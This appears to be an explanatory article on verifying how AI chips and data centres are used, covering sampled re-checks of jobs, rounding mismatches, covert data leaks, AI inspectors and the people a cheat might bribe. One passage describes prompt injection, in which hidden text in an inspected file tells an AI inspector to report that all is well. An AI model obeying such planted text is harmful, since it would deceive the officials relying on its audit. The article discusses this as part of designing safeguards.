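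Repeating a large AI job takes powerful chips that neither side can fully check. The design gives such a chip the inputs but not the answer the operator claimed, so a sabotaged chip can't just copy it. A much simpler trusted device then compares the chip's answer with the operator's.

An operator gains little by bribing the engineer who runs one of the three computers, since its results wouldn't match those of the other two. Bribing all three engineers might work, but they answer to different governments. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to find its faults. Most of the components exist, but nobody has built the whole system or tested it against a determined attacker.

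### How much random checking can reveal

The system checks only a sample of jobs. As with counting servers, the sample size needed depends on the share of jobs that break the rules and hardly at all on the total number of jobs. If 0.1% of jobs break the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Even a small share of requests can be a large amount of work. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is 17 million. Repeated checks help because a cheat has to escape every one. If an operator breaks the rules in 0.01% of jobs, 3,000 checks a day have about a 26% chance of catching the operator on the first day and a 95% chance within ten days.

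Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. These are mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly, and they don't reveal its private data. Researchers have produced one for a 13-billion-parameter language model in 803 seconds on a single A100 chip. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

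### Cost, rounding errors and hidden work

Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the cluster of 29,000 H100s in the earlier example, at $400,000 a server, those limits would be $144 million and $14 million. The cost is uncertain because it depends on how much traffic enters and leaves the servers. Training would probably cost more to monitor than everyday use. A few hundred chips can handle customer requests without the rest of the cluster, but a training run may need either one boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster cables inside it.

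A second objection is that two computers can get different answers to the same sum even when nobody is cheating. AI chips round their results, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Over billions of operations, such differences can change a model's output. Someone who is cheating can also blame rounding when results don't match.

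Cankaya proposes recording everything that affects the order, including the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together, so that another computer can reproduce the original rounding exactly. This has worked for a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software is a proof of concept and not yet efficient.

The most serious objection is that an operator can do the forbidden work elsewhere. Taps in declared data centres cannot detect work in a secret one, so the system depends on somebody first tracking the chips. An operator might also slip data past the taps by radio or through the power lines, among other ways. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below about a kilobit a second than to stop them completely. At one kilobit a second, copying out a model of 100 gigabytes would take about 25 years. But the same leak could carry nearly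 11 megabytes a day, or well over a million words, which is plenty for sending questions to a hidden model and reading its answers.

Timed memory tests could make it harder to hide work on a server. The verifier fills the server's spare memory with random data and then asks for parts of it. A server that had deleted the data to make room for a secret job would have to fetch it from another machine, which takes one or two millionths of a second instead of about a tenth of a millionth. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can use this delay to distinguish one server's memory from another's.

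### What the IAPS and Oxford proposals add

Avellar's proposals for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) target smugglers and buyers who lie about their business, not hostile governments running their own data centres. Besides location checks, the proposals include automated searches of company records to find hidden owners, and comparisons of a buyer's declared use with its known line of business. These methods are useful even if they can be evaded, as long as they make evasion more expensive. They are much closer to use than MIRI's system, but they can't show what a particular job was for.

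The Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues fills a gap in the other two proposals by recommending satellite images and intelligence, which can reveal a building that its owner never declared. Cankaya draws on another publication from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, a design for taps in which processors from both sides calculate the fingerprints. The three proposals make most sense in sequence, starting with chip tracking and the search for undeclared buildings and ending with the monitoring of individual jobs.

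### AI systems as inspectors

Even a perfect record of a job has to be judged. A computer can check whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a fraud takes interpretation. Human inspectors can't read millions of records, and the operator would not want them to. Cankaya therefore suggests putting AI inspectors in the isolated room. One experimental system lets an AI auditor read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits what it can leak.

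An AI inspector can't be bribed with cash, but an operator can try to deceive it. A file might contain hidden text that instructs the inspector to report that all is well, an attack known as prompt injection. Copies of one model would probably all fall for the same trick, so running ten of them doesn't give the protection of ten independent inspectors. A smuggler can also still bribe the person who writes the AI's instructions or chooses which files it reads.

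### The new people worth bribing

Each measurement depends on people who could falsify it.

| Person | What a bribe could buy | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of the manufacturer's signing key | A valid certificate for a fake chip | Require several people to sign |
| Firmware writer | An update that makes some chips report falsely | Publish a fingerprint of every version; outside review |
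| Landmark operator | A clock that starts late, so a distant chip looks near | Landmarks with different owners |
| Sensor installer | A cable that bypasses the tap | Inspectors from both sides trace the cables |
| Official who grants exceptions | Missing chips listed as "under repair" | Time limits and random visits |

Bribing one of these key holders or engineers could be worth far more than bribing an ordinary inspector. If a corrupt engineer could make the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence (about 12,500 servers) pass every check, the profit would be about $3.6 billion at the Keelung rate, compared with $37 million for the whole Keelung order. But a government can watch a dozen such people much more closely than it can watch hundreds of inspectors.

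With Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia holds several of these roles. It makes the chips, supplies the values that count as correct, and runs the service that gives the verdict. It also sells to the customers under inspection. Commerce could reduce this conflict of interest by running its own landmarks and checking the signatures itself.

Publication makes it harder to give one customer special treatment. If Nvidia published the fingerprint of every firmware version, an outside auditor could spot a chip running a version that nobody else had. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects, but this doesn't reveal how the chip's firmware or the verification service works. Publication also helps only if someone competent reads what is published. Some details, such as the dates of random visits, have to stay secret until afterwards.

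A split key divides the power to sign certificates among several people. Suppose there are five holders and any three can sign together. If each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. Requiring all five to sign would make forgery harder still, but any one of them could then block an honest certificate and demand payment to release it. Splitting the key doesn't help if all the holders rely on the same false document when they approve a certificate.

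MIRI's isolated room is a form of joint custody, since no result leaves until every side's computer has produced the same one. Its weakness is that any side can block a result by making its own computer produce a different one. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such mismatches, with an investigation if a side exceeds it. The limit has to be tight. If the system checks 3,000 jobs a day and allows three unexplained mismatches, an operator that breaks the rules in 0.1% of its jobs will stay within the limit on most days.

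Someone must then decide whether a mismatch came from a faulty chip or a lie by the operator. An operator would pay a lot to have the chip blamed, and a dishonest official could extort money by threatening to report a lie. Repeating the check on different machines will expose a fault in the checking equipment, but not one that occurred during the original job. To handle faults in the original job, the two sides could agree in advance on how many faults each type of chip normally produces, and open the operator's repair records to both whenever the count exceeds that number.
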